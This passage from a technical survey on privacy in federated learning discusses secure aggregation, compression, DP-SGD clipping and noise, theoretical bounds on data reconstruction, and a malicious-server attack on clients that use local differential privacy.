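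Quantisation works with secure aggregation but saves less than it does without it. Bonawitz and colleagues report that with 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as without masks. Most of the increase arises because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, and every masked entry must have room for that sum. If the clients send only signs, the total for each entry has 1,025 possible values and needs 11 bits. One-bit compression therefore makes the masked messages about 2.4 times smaller, compared with 16 times without masks.

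Compression and secure aggregation together leave an attacker with fewer equations per unknown than either does alone. If every client projects a ResNet-18 gradient to 1% of its size, secure aggregation gives the server only 112,000 numbers in total, however many clients take part. Three clients with 16 CIFAR images each have more unknown pixel values than that, though an attacker with a strong prior might still approximate the images well.

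### Clipping and noise

An attacker who already knows most of the data can learn a lot from an exact sum. Differential privacy covers this case. A randomised procedure F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[F(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D′) in S] + δ

With δ near zero, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. Differential privacy can also protect a client's whole dataset rather than a single example, but this requires more noise.

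The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence before adding noise. For each step, the client

1. computes a separate gradient for each example;
2. shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which is called clipping;
3. adds up the gradients;
4. adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.

The gradient (8, 10, −6, −5) has length 15. Clipping it to length C = 3 gives (1.6, 2, −1.2, −1). With σ = 1, each entry then gets noise of typical size σC = 3, which hides a single example. The noise does not increase with the number of examples, so the sum of a thousand similar gradients would still be clearly visible.

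Clipping alone is a doubtful defence. Liu and colleagues found that it did not change the upper bound on the error of Wang and colleagues' attack, as expected, since clipping keeps the gradient's direction. But Sami and colleagues report that MineGrad failed when clients clipped their gradients to 1. This result may depend on how the gradients were clipped, because scaling a whole gradient does not change the ratios between its entries.

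Privacy loss also accumulates over training. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximation

ε ≈ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / σ

where q is the probability that an example takes part in a step and T is the number of steps. For q = 0.01, T = 10,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 3.4. Four times as many steps would double it.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after summing the updates, the finished model is private, but an honest-but-curious server has already seen the updates. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything. With 100 clients, this makes the noise in the sum ten times as large as if the server had added it once. You et al. cite a system in which local noise changed accuracy by as much as 24% at ε = 10 and 52% at ε = 1.

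Secure aggregation offers a compromise in which each of the 100 clients adds a tenth of the noise. That is too little to protect the client's own update, but the server sees only the sum, where the noise adds up to the full amount. Colluding clients weaken this protection because they can subtract their own noise from the sum.

### Limits on reconstruction

Differential privacy limits how well an observer can tell whether an example was in the data. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, derived a limit on reconstruction. If each number in an example lies in a range of width R, an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least

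R² / (4(e^ε − 1))

Here ε is the parameter of Rényi differential privacy, a variant that measures privacy loss as a kind of average. For a value between 0 and 100, such as an age, and ε = 2, the lower bound on the mean squared error is 391, so the attacker's estimate is typically off by at least about 20. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the same ε gives an RMSE of at least 0.2, or a PSNR of at most 14 dB. At ε = 10, the bound allows a PSNR of 49 dB, which is practically a perfect copy.

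The theorem covers only unbiased attackers, whose estimates are right on average, so it excludes attackers with priors. In one CIFAR-10 test, Guo and colleagues used a tighter method to obtain a minimum squared error of 0.1 for a model with 64% accuracy. An attacker who ignored the model and guessed the average colour would have an error of only about 0.06. This guess is biased, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that the minimum is a poor guide to real attacks.

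Hayes and colleagues bounded how often an attacker can identify a missing training example from ten candidates. The attacker knows every other training example and sees all the noisy gradients. A blind guess would be right 10% of the time. With ε = 4 and 100 steps, no attack can succeed more than about 20% of the time if each example takes part in 1% of the steps, or about 35% if it takes part in 99%. The same ε can therefore give quite different protection against reconstruction.

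They also built an attack that nearly reaches these limits, with success rates of about 15% and 32%. At every step, it computes each candidate's clipped gradient, multiplies it entry by entry with the noisy gradient, and adds up the results. It then picks the candidate with the highest total.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, proved a bound that covers biased attackers too. They first calculate the most information, γ bits, that the noisy training steps can reveal about one example. They then compare this with how unpredictable the data are. In the simplest case, where an example consists of n independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance, the attacker's RMSE is at least

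2^(−γ/n) × the RMSE of the best guess without the model

With n = 10, leaking 10 bits could at most halve the error. For a model trained at ε = 16 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the error is provably at least 51% of that of the best blind guess, and at least 59% for LPIPS features. The model had 96.1% accuracy, one percentage point less than without noise.

This limit is in bits, unlike a count of transmitted numbers, and holds however many numbers the client sends. But it is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's photographs much more accurately than average.

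### Whether the guarantee is stricter than necessary

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is too strict a standard for protection against reconstruction. Their example is a linear network that reveals only the sum of its input photographs. The sum hides the individual photographs from an attacker without prior knowledge, but it is not differentially private for any ε, because changing one photograph always changes the sum. They also show that, for a two-layer network, a standard way of achieving differential privacy requires noise whose variance grows with the number of hidden units, which makes the gradient useless for training.

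Experiments by Hayes and colleagues partly support this view. An attack that matched noisy gradients without a shortlist began to work on CIFAR-10 only once ε reached between 1,000 and 10,000. Clients who worry only about such attackers could use much less noise than usually recommended.

The sum in the example protects the photographs only while the attacker knows none of them. A server that already has one of the photographs can subtract it from the sum, just as a server colluding with a client can subtract that client's update under secure aggregation. Differential privacy is strict because it also protects people when the attacker already knows some of the inputs.

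Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, reply that much of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from imprecise conversions between ε and actual risk. They work from the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, which a single ε summarises poorly. This let them use about 20% less noise at the same risk, and raised accuracy on a text classification task from 52% to 70%.

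They also measure how much an attack improves on a blind guess. For state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard analysis puts the worst-case improvement at more than 99 percentage points, and theirs puts it at 52. For an attacker trying to infer whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the improvement is less than 0.001 percentage points. This answers the complaint about lost accuracy, but Liu and colleagues' main point still holds, because some updates prevent reconstruction without meeting any differential privacy guarantee.

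### Compressing before or after adding noise

A differentially private output keeps its guarantee under any further calculation that does not use the data again. A client can therefore add noise first and then prune, round or project the result. It can also use error feedback, as long as the error memory stores only what compression removed from noisy gradients.

Compressing before adding noise is riskier than the reverse, especially with top-k. Suppose position 7 is among a client's k largest entries only when a certain photograph is in the batch. If the client chooses the positions and then adds noise only to the values, the server sees position 7 with probability 1 when the photograph is there and 0 when it is not. This violates (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every finite ε unless δ is 1.

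Choosing the positions after adding noise solves this problem but may select the wrong entries. In a gradient with ten million entries and noise of standard deviation 1, about 10,000 entries exceed 3.3 in absolute value through noise alone. With σ = 1, clipping limits a single example's whole gradient to length 1 in the same units. A client with few examples that keeps only the largest 10,000 entries (0.1%) would therefore send mostly noise.

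Rounding before adding noise can undo the clipping. In the QSGD example, the client may round the gradient to (10, 10, −5, −5), which increases its length from 15 to 15.8. A client that rounds first must clip again afterwards or add enough noise for the greater length.

Projecting gradients before adding noise is safe if the random vectors do not depend on the data and the client adjusts the clipping to the projected gradients. It also seems to reduce the noise a great deal. With unit noise per entry, the noise vector has a length of about 3,162 for ten million entries and about 100 for ten thousand.

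But a random projection shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With ten thousand random directions, that factor is about 32, because they contain, on average, 0.1% of the gradient's squared length, or about 3.2% of its length. Clipping the projected gradient to a smaller length would allow less noise, but each step would still cover only a small part of the gradient.

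The client gains more if it can find directions that contain most of the gradient. If ten thousand directions captured 90% of the gradient's length, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 28 times higher. The client must choose these directions without using private data, for example from public images or from earlier noisy updates.

Training only a few parameters of a pretrained model is a simple way to do this. Hayes and colleagues trained just the last layer of an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, using DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.00001:

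| Privacy budget ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% |
| No noise | 93.9% |

At ε = 10, training a small part of the network with noise lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. However, the experiment was not federated, and the pretrained features were unusually suitable because CIFAR-10 contains the same kinds of objects as ImageNet.

With LoRA, the two matrices complicate matters. If a client adds noise b to matrix B and noise a to A, the correction becomes

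(B + b)(A + a) = BA + Ba + bA + ba

The last term multiplies noise by noise. FFA-LoRA avoids two of the three error terms because it freezes A and leaves only bA.

### An attack on local differential privacy

You et al. attacked clients that clip their own gradients and add noise themselves, with differential privacy at ε = 10. In this attack, the server is malicious and designs the model, but it needs only one update from the victim. Earlier attacks of this kind add layers that produce very large gradients. Clipping then shrinks all the entries, and the noise obscures them.

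The new attack reduces the number of non-zero entries in the gradient before the client clips it. The server adds a fully connected layer in which each example produces a gradient at only one unit. For a batch of 16, at most 16 units have non-zero gradients, compared with 1,024 in an earlier attack. If the entries are of similar size, each is about eight times as large after clipping as in the earlier attack. The model also includes an image segmentation network that blacks out the background, which removes more entries. Sending less information helps the attacker here because the remaining entries are larger relative to the noise.

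The server then estimates the strength of the noise by adding inputs that are always zero, so their gradients contain only noise. It uses these gradients to filter the reconstruction. In the published example, the main subject of the photograph, a dog, is recognisable, while an older attack recovers only noise.

The result is consistent with the theory, since ε = 10 permits a large leak in the worst case. It does not show that an honest-but-curious server could do the same with an ordinary model. You and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems in which clients do not verify the model, and a client that checked could see the added layers.
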